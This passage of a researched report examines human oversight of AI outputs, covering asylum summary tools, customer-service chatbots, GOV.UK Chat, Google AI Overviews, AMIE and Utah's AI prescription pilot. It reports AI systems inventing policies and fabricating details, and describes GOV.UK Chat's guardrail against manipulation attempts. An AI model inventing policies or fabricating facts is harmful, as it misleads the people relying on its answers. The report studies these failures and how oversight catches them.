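Open Rights Group wants the inspector to examine the two tools directly, but as of October 2026 no independent inspection of them had taken place. Illingworth reports that the Home Office does not plan an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", although every asylum caseworker can now use them. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, upheld the department's refusal to release further information about the evaluation of the pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home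 Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

In November 2025 Norris told Parliament that the department was also developing an assistant to help caseworkers write letters. A caseworker who has to explain a refusal in their own words has a reason to go back to the transcript, and may notice something the summary left out. If the assistant drafts the explanation from the summary, the caseworker could lose that opportunity.

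## Systems that answer the public with no one checking first

An asylum caseworker who doubts a summary can open the transcript. Customer-service chatbots, phones that summarise the news and search tools that write answers do similar work, but no employee checks their output before the public sees it. The first person who could notice an error is therefore usually the person it misleads.

### A wrong fare rule, an invented policy and false headlines

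In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but the airline did not allow claims after travel. The answer linked to the page with the correct rule, but Moffatt relied on what the chatbot said and paid the full fare.

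Moffatt discovered the error when the airline refused the refund. In February 2023, three months after the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Air Canada still refused to pay. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees. The link did not protect the airline either, because Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Journalists who looked at the site the week of the ruling found no chatbot there.

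The chat took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and the airline did not explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The case shows who may have to pay for an unchecked answer, but it provides little evidence of how often current models answer incorrectly.

Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for writing code, used generative AI to answer support emails. In April 2025, some customers found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One asked why and received a reply, signed "Sam", that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure. Cursor had no such policy. The customer posted the reply on Reddit, where others said they were cancelling. About three hours later, an employee wrote there that the reply was a bot's mistake. Michael Truell, a co-founder, later apologised, blamed the logouts on a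 change to login security, and said the customer had received a refund. Cursor also began labelling AI-written support emails. The number of customers it lost is not public. A support employee checking the reply before it was sent would probably have known that the policy did not exist.

In December 2024 Apple's iPhones in the UK began combining several notifications into one short summary. A summary under the BBC's name falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of an American health insurer, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this, and it complained to Apple on 13 December. More false headlines followed, including one that named the winner of the world darts championship before the final was played. On 16 January 2025, nearly five weeks after the BBC's complaint, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version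 of its software. The change reached other iPhones later that month. In September Apple brought the summaries back as an option, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

The summaries mainly harmed the BBC's reputation, although the BBC had not written them and could not see them before its readers did. A reader could have found the real story only by opening the notification.

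All three errors became public because someone had a reason to dispute them. A Cursor customer who believed the reply and bought a second subscription would have left no public record of the error. These incidents, like the court decisions on invented citations, therefore cannot show how often errors occur. Measuring an error rate requires testing a system on a large set of questions, as the British government did with its own chatbot.

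### How GOV.UK Chat answers a question

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about government guidance on subjects such as tax, benefits and driving. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype in 2023. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK phone app. GDS opened the tool to all app users on 26 March 2026 but did not publicise it until 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

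The tool is a RAG system. Two official accounts, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, from GDS's parent department, and GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), describe how the version in the app pilot worked:

1. Software looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers in the question. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user.
2. A language model checks whether the user is trying to trick the system into an inappropriate answer. GDS counted 508 such attempts in the two pilots and reports that none succeeded.
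3. A model decides what kind of request it is. The tool does not give advice, so someone who asks what they should do gets a pointer to something useful instead. If the question is ambiguous, the tool can ask the user to clarify it.
4. For a question that guidance can answer, a search component finds passages with a similar meaning, then moves the more current and relevant types of document up the list.
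5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes an answer from those passages. If they answer only part of the question, it gives a partial answer.
6. Another call to a model checks the answer against a list of rules. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

The user then receives the answer with links to the pages behind it, after an average of 10.7 seconds.

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but the tool searches only about 100,000. GDS leaves out types of document that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot. Software splits the remaining pages into roughly 700,000 blocks and keeps the headings with each block, so a sentence that applies only to self-employed parents can reach the model with the heading that shows this. When a department publishes or changes a page, the system updates its index.

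### What 90 percent accuracy means

GDS reports that accuracy has risen from 76 percent in its earliest benchmark to 90 percent. It credits the rise to its data scientists and to better models. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance. Caddy's 80 percent was the share of drafts that supervisors passed on unchanged, so the two figures are not comparable, even though Caddy draws partly on the same guidance.

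Under this strict definition, a flawed answer may contain nothing false. GDS explains that the tool has often answered some parts of the question and missed others. But Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* points out that an answer can give the general rule correctly and leave out the exception or threshold that changes what it means. A parent who reads how many hours of free childcare are available, but not that there is an income limit, may accept a job because of that answer. The 90 percent figure does not separate such omissions from trivial ones.

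The tool answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If 90 percent of those answers are accurate, then of every 1,000 such questions, 792 get an accurate answer, 88 get a flawed one and 120 get none. At those rates, the tool would have given up to 1,300 flawed answers to the 15,000 questions it received in the first seven weeks after launch.

The government hopes for far more use than that. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in May. The government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, says that some call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and cites research suggesting that the tool could answer up to half of callers' questions. If it gave 50,000 answers a day, about 5,000 would be flawed. Many people ask the same things, so one flawed answer could reach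 thousands of them, whereas a call-centre agent who misremembers a rule misleads only their own callers.

### What stands in for a reviewer

The "Human review" entry in DSIT's official record describes review by the user, who can see which pages informed the answer and is encouraged by the tool to check them. Any other safeguard depends on how GDS designed the system and what its staff find later.

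| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Official guidance as the only source | Answers based on unreliable websites | An answer that drops a condition from the guidance |
| Refusals and partial answers | Guesses where the guidance is silent | A confident answer to a misunderstood question |
| Handover to a person | A dead end for someone with an unusual case | Errors in cases that the software treats as routine |
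| Automatic checks on the answer | Personal data, political rhetoric | A polite answer with the wrong figure |
| Links and warnings | Errors that the user looks up | Errors that nobody looks up |
| Later audits | Repeats of an error | The original error |

Restricting the sources deals with a weakness that fact-checkers found in general chatbots. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several applied one UK nation's rules to all four. A tool that searches only current official pages should give fewer outdated answers, but it can still fail to mention that a rule applies only in England.

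General chatbots also hardly ever decline to answer. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) put questions based on GOV.UK pages to 11 general models. Without example answers, no model declined more than 1.4 percent of the time. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 out of 1, but a minority of very poor answers pulled its average down to 0.81. An ideal system would not have declined any questions, since all of them had answers on GOV.UK, but a model that declined the ones it was about to get wrong would have been safer. GOV.UK Chat left 12 percent of questions unanswered partly because it is cautious in this way.

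A refusal helps more if someone else then answers the question. Kenya's PROMPTS passes urgent questions to nurses, but GOV.UK Chat has no such handover yet. GDS is working on connecting users to a department's support staff within the same conversation. For now, users have to find the right helpline themselves.

The automatic check on answers looks mainly for unsuitable content. The developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, gives personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples. An answer with the wrong income limit would break none of those rules. An earlier note, *Output guardrails* (2024), explains why the developers did not add more checks. They considered a separate model call for each rule but chose one call for all of them. This was faster and cheaper, but it was less transparent and the long prompt could fail. They also worried that false alarms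 would block good answers.

Faster answers may make this check harder to keep. By March 2027, GDS plans to show users the first part of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, according to the government's roadmap page *GOV.UK app*. Users would then see part of an answer before the complete answer could be checked, and GDS acknowledges it will have to redesign some of its safeguards.

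Warning users that answers may be wrong has been difficult. GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some people in early tests thought the answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, while others were sure they would spot any mistake. The designers replaced a single page of warnings with a series of timed messages, and asked users to click "I understand" or "tell me more". Even then, just under 80 percent of participants understood that an answer could contain inaccurate information. One of the app's three opening screens is now devoted to the warning, according to GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

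GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, and software flags possible problems for staff to review. But a flaw they find may persist for a while, because GDS avoids fixes aimed at particular questions. The tool covers so many subjects that every change has to work across all of them.

### How well links work in Google's AI Overviews

Links protect users only if someone opens them and the pages support the answer. Several audits have checked the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above many search results.

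*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examines 7,583 overviews collected from popular searches in spring 2026. The researchers split the overviews into about 98,000 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11 percent of them. Most often no cited page mentioned the claim, but sometimes a page contradicted it. The cited pages supported every claim in only 42 percent of the overviews. The researchers' software did not read social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would fall to about 5 percent.

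Agnoli, Barna and colleagues ran a more demanding test that September, reported in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). They gave Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. Google wrote an overview for 96.4 percent of the questions. One model compared the overviews with their sources, and another graded them against the physicians' lists.

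| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Checkable statements that a linked page supported | 57% (estimate) |
| Statements that gave a fact with no link | 21% |
| Points earned for accuracy | 54% |
| Points earned for completeness | 22% |
| Overviews containing an error that physicians had warned against | 22% of 2,065 |
| Overviews that referred an emergency with suitable urgency | 95% of 413 |

The 57 percent figure has a wide confidence interval, from 45 to 69 percent, and is far below the result Xu and colleagues found for health searches, where sources supported about 95 percent of claims. Agnoli and colleagues used longer, more complicated questions and a stricter automated judge. They also checked each statement against the pages linked to it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited. Checking only the linked pages is more realistic for someone who clicks the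 link beside a sentence.

The 22 percent with a foreseen error covers only questions for which physicians had named a specific mistake to avoid, so it is not a general error rate. One such mistake was to recommend blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Missing content was much more common and accounted for 89 percent of the accuracy points the overviews lost. GOV.UK Chat's flawed answers are often incomplete too. The overviews' completeness score may be low partly because the physicians wrote their lists for slightly longer answers than Google's.

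Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest. Gemini, the model that writes them, may draw mainly on its training rather than on the pages it links to, but Agnoli and colleagues could not test this. Opening the links can still expose some errors, though omissions would be harder to notice. When one parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the linked pages recommended.

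These audits measured the answers but not what readers did with them, so they cannot show how many people were harmed. The answers from GOV.UK Chat should be better supported by their sources, because the system searches only official guidance and GDS tests whether its answers stick to the passages it retrieves.

### The case for answering without review

Someone who wonders at midnight, when no office is open, whether they qualify for Pension Credit, a benefit for older people on low incomes, can get a reply in seconds. According to the launch announcement, many people around retirement don't claim what they are owed because they don't know about it or find the process daunting. For them, even an incomplete answer with a link to the right page may be much better than nothing. The United States also has an official chatbot, on America.gov (Washenko, 2026, *There's now an official US government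 AI chatbot*).

So far the evidence of benefit to users is modest. In a survey of app users, 73 percent found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64 percent were satisfied, but GDS lists only 45 survey responses for the app pilot. DSIT reports that the web version was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but only comparable to the site's ordinary search, which shows people the guidance itself. The tool is also out of reach for some of the people who struggle most to get advice. It works only in the phone app, which needs Android 10 or later on Android phones, and Computer Weekly describes parts of the app that some disabled users cannot navigate easily. The government has promised to keep its helplines open.

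Reviewing every answer would need a large staff. At three minutes each, 50,000 answers a day would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 people working eight-hour shifts. If one answer in ten is flawed, reviewers who corrected 70 percent of the flawed answers and spoiled 0.5 percent of the good ones would remove a net total of about 3,300 errors a day. That is about 46 minutes of work per error, which is not obviously too much. The delay is a stronger objection, since users would have to wait for a free reviewer, perhaps until morning. An organisation can start with full review and remove it in stages.

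Newer models make fewer mistakes, which weakens the argument for review. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test by the start-up Oumi for *The New York Times*, using the SimpleQA questions. The overviews were right 85 percent of the time with Gemini 2 and 91 percent with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that Oumi could not verify from the links rose from 37 to 56 percent, so the more accurate system was harder for users to check. Google disputes the study. GOV.UK Chat uses Claude Sonnet 4, which is already well behind the best models, and GDS can replace it as better ones appear.

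Human advisers make mistakes too. According to Public Sector Network, Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told *The Times* that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". That may be true, but to test it, experts would have to score helpline answers by the standard GDS uses for the chatbot, which fails incomplete answers. Helpline staff can also ask about the caller's circumstances and may have the caller's file open, which GOV.UK Chat does not.

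## Moving from checking every case to checking a sample

An organisation may have too few staff to check every answer but not trust a model enough to leave its answers unchecked. Google DeepMind has tested a system that interviews patients on its own but leaves the medical advice to a doctor. In Utah, doctors are checking each of an AI system's prescription renewals, and they will check only a sample if its record is good enough.

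### AMIE's interviews and the physician who approves the advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google DeepMind's research system for interviewing patients by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guardrailed" version that is not allowed to give individual medical advice (a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient). One model writes the questions, and another checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites it if it contains such advice. After the interview, the system drafts a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. A primary-care physician later reviews these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

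The patient sees AMIE's questions without anyone checking them first, but a physician reviews the advice before the patient receives it. The physician can check the summary against the transcript to catch any misreporting of what the patient said. But if AMIE failed to ask an important question, the physician has to notice that the answer is missing.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios to test the system. Each scenario ran once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview, and other physicians rated the quality.

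| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with no individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Messages the reviewer approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Leading diagnosis correct (automated rating) | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

Reviewing an AMIE case took a physician about 40 percent less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. AMIE's notes were longer than the clinicians', so they took slightly more time to review.

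The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in about 13. This fits the expectation that reviewers can add more errors than they remove when the draft is already good. But the edits may have been more useful than the diagnosis ratings suggest, because reviewers often removed fabricated details or told the patient to seek more urgent care, and these changes may not affect the ratings. Vedadi and colleagues also note that the best drafts had the most room to get worse, and that the reviewers had not been trained for this task.

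The clinicians had no training in interviewing without giving advice, so the comparison probably underestimates them. The patients were actors with scripted illnesses, which are simpler than real cases. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed the researchers. The system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now obsolete, and a stronger model might leave reviewers even less to improve.

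AMIE's reviewers still check every case. Vedadi and colleagues also describe Mo, a medical chatbot from the French company Alan, which sends its replies straight to patients. A doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation, but the patient may have acted on the reply by then.

### The terms of Utah's prescription programme

Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. State law reserves this task for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend rules for a limited trial. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

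The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network for exchanging prescription records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It approves the renewal if the answers fit its guidelines, and refers the case to a physician if they conflict or suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

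| Phase | Patients covered | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The signed agreement requires physicians to check renewals for 250 patients in total, whereas Medical Economics (2026) reported that they would check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so a check of 250 per class would have covered more than 2,000 renewals before any went out unreviewed. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, some drugs could reach phase two without a physician having checked any of their renewals.

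According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check 10 percent of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires it to check all of them. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed.

The programme has moved more slowly than the company hoped. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare found that the programme was still in phase one. The agreement was for 12 months with one possible extension. The state has presumably extended it, since Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a blog post from 1 December, describes the trial as still running.

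### Results after five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician.

Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. The rate rises to 97 percent if approval by either physician is enough to count a renewal as appropriate. This method can only raise the rate, because second physicians reviewed only the objections and might also have objected to some of the approved renewals.

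The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a new medicine, the physician could have missed the problem too. The state has started an independent review.

An earlier update on the state's page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers the first three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the company rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

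The agreement uses the rate at which physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark, but it sets no pass mark. Utah did set targets in a similar trial with another company, Legion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98 percent agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent over the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91 or 97 percent would miss the first target, although the two trials may measure agreement differently.

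### What doctors and patient groups object to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that every renewal requires a clinical judgment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the trial. The members had learned of the trial only after it launched. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, which is true only of phase one (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group.

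The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system can safely act on its own. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review in such trials becomes "episodic rather than continuous". TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports two concerns from Michelle Mello of Stanford: the contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient, and a company may later change an approved system with less scrutiny than the system first received.

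The state's best counterargument is that doctors working without AI may not check renewals carefully. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of renewal requests with little individual review of recent tests or symptoms. Doctronic's system asks each patient more questions than that doctor would. A patient who cannot get a renewal may also go without the drug. The department concedes that precise national data on how thoroughly doctors review renewals are limited, so nobody can yet compare their error rate with the system's.

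### What 250 cases without a serious error can show

Suppose physicians check n renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is q, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − q)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 250 cases the bound is 3/250, or 1.2 percent. A system that made a serious error in 1.2 percent of renewals would still have about a one in twenty chance of handling 250 cases without making one.

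| Cases checked, no serious error found | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But if the state wanted to rule out a rate above 100 serious errors per 100,000 renewals, it would need 3,000 cases with no serious errors. Phases one and two together would provide about 1,250 cases, or somewhat more because some patients renew several drugs.

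The bound is also an average over all the drugs. If only 12 of the 250 patients took a blood thinner and all 12 cases were clean, the upper bound for that group would be about 22 percent. The agreement covers several such drugs, including apixaban and rivaroxaban, and mistakes with them can cause serious bleeding or a stroke.

### Why the true rate could be higher than the bound

The 3/n rule assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only a share d, the upper bound after a clean record rises to 3/(nd). The physicians who reviewed drafted patient messages missed two thirds of the faulty ones. At that detection rate, if reviewers found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 3.6 percent. For errors that leave no trace in the information the reviewer sees, d is close to zero and a clean record provides almost no bound.

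The rule also depends on later cases resembling the ones physicians checked. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more cases, because physicians considered 31 percent of its referrals overly cautious. That might spare many patients a delay, but the old version would have referred the newly approved cases, so its clean record on approvals would not include cases like them. The company also hopes to add other drugs, including some diabetes and weight-loss medicines. The patients may change too, for instance if people who learn to get around the questions start using the service.

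Sampling in phase three could reveal such a change, but slowly. If physicians check a random 5 percent of renewals, an average of about 20 serious errors will occur for each one they find, assuming they recognise every error in the sample. If they check 10 percent, the average is about 10. These averages are the same whether errors are common or rare. Like the Home Office's checks on asylum summaries, sampling does not protect people whose cases are not checked.

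In phase three, the pharmacist is normally the last professional to see a renewal before the patient takes the drug. The agreement requires a label showing that AI issued the prescription, and the pharmacist can refer the prescription to a physician. The pharmacist may notice a dangerous combination of drugs, but is unlikely to know what the patient told the AI.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

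Reviewers who check a random sample spend much of their time on cases with nothing wrong. Routing by confidence is meant to reduce that time. The system estimates how likely each output is to be right, handles those with high estimates itself and sends the rest to a person. The estimate may come from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, from the model's rating of its own answer, or from whether it gives the same answer when asked several times.

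In the hypothetical service, 400 of 10,000 replies are wrong, and reviewers correct 70 percent of the errors they are shown. Suppose they now check only the 2,000 replies with the lowest confidence. If confidence predicts errors well and 300 of the errors are in that group, reviewers correct 210, leaving 190 across all replies. Checking everything would leave 120, before counting errors the reviewers add, but would take five times the work. If confidence doesn't predict errors at all, the group contains only about 80, and about 344 remain after review.

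This system misses confident fabrications. A model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time it is asked, so nothing marks the answer as doubtful. The model that confirmed the wrong chief executive of PayPal might well have passed such a filter. The system can also fail to flag omissions, because something a patient never mentioned need not make the model less certain.

Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India that sends questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives. The nurse-midwives vote on an answer, which improves the system's knowledge for future questions. This works well when the software detects that it cannot answer, but a wrong answer that looks complete never reaches them.

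Doctronic's referrals rely on fixed rules as well as uncertainty, and its five-month results give a rough idea of how much such routing misses. Of every 1,000 requests, the system referred 280, and physicians considered about 193 of those referrals justified. It recommended renewing the other 720, but the first physician wanted more information in about 65 of these, and neither physician approved in about 22. The routing therefore caught about 75 percent of the cases that physicians thought needed a closer look if the 65 count as misses, or about 90 percent if only the 22 do.

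In phase one, a physician can stop the remaining 22 to 65 before they reach the pharmacy. In phase three, they would go through unless a pharmacist or the company's automatic monitoring stopped them, and the physicians' sample would include only a few. At the same rates, there would be about 2,200 to 6,500 such cases in every 100,000 requests. Most might be harmless, since a physician who wants another test result has not necessarily found an error. But the count could also be too low, because it includes only what the physicians noticed. Under the agreement, a language model also reviews every patient interaction and could flag some of these cases, but it may miss the same errors as the first system. The physicians who sample the confident cases can catch errors that both systems have missed.

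### What the law counts as human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets the rules on human oversight of "high-risk" AI. This category includes many systems that help authorities decide asylum or benefit claims, and many medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
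- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system or stop it safely

How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to check each output before it takes effect. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A system with sampling review could therefore comply if its overseers had enough information to notice problems and enough authority to stop it. Being able to reverse an output is less useful once someone has acted on it, for example when a patient has already taken the wrong drug.

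Under the Act, Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as asylum and benefits, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply to either group.

Utah is considering a stricter definition of review. According to Nonalgorithmic, draft legislation that the state's AI office posted on 24 November 2026 defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards would not count, so phases two and three of Doctronic's programme would not meet the definition. Such systems could still operate, but only under a temporary agreement with the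 state, which could not waive liability for malpractice.

In October, Utah approved three more trials that could lead to unreviewed care (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The new trials include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and outside evaluators will take part (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

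The draft also covers reviewers who see every case. Nonalgorithmic reports that review would not count as meaningful if the clinician were overloaded, rushed or missing the facts needed to judge the case. A skim that satisfies California's exemption for drafted messages would probably fail Utah's test.

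## Whether reviewers notice errors, and what helps them

A clinician who met Utah's draft standard, with enough time and all the facts, could still approve a wrong answer. Live deployments seldom show how often this happens. Researchers can measure it by planting errors, or by using cases with known answers, and counting how many errors reviewers catch.

### Wrong suggestions about medical images

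In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) breaks down the results by the radiologists' experience in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. In a second experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries on 20 scans, with and without AI markings, some of which were false.

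| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated normal, no AI | Same scans rated normal, false AI marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments but protected readers fully only in the second, where each percentage comes from just 30 readings. One possible reason is that a marking points to a spot the expert can inspect, while a suggested rating covers the whole image. The danger in practice is smaller than the mammogram results suggest, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's would be and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

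A missing flag can mislead readers too. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. The problem is not specific to AI. In a study of physicians, the same wrong advice reduced accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

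AI can still improve image reading overall. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading work by 44 percent. Sánchez suggests that this works because a radiologist can check a marked region with little effort, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

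### Flawed advice and faulty drafts in text

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested written advice from GPT-4o on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult the model's recommendations. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

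Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5 and 76.1 percent of cases, respectively. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the second group's first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62 percent of those cases. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger. All participants had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

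Those physicians could recognise bad advice only by working out the case themselves. The 20 physicians who reviewed drafted patient messages with planted errors missed two thirds of the faulty ones, even though someone reviewing a draft reply or a summary often has a source to compare it with, which should make the task easier. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that these 20 physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

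This is surprising because an omission leaves no text for the reviewer to question, and O'Kane and colleagues conclude from simulations of AI scribes that omissions may be especially hard to identify. The message experiment included only four faulty drafts, so it cannot settle the question. A reviewer who skims may miss both kinds of error.

Six emergency physicians did better in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One fabrication is far too few to establish a detection rate. The audit also found six omissions, but when the physicians wrote notes for those patients without AI, they left out the same details 58 percent of the time. Some of the omitted details may therefore have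 been unimportant.

Reviewers who have no reason to suspect a planted error may do much worse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. An official who checks a single page should catch more, because peer reviewers also judge a paper's originality and importance.

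### How much users report checking

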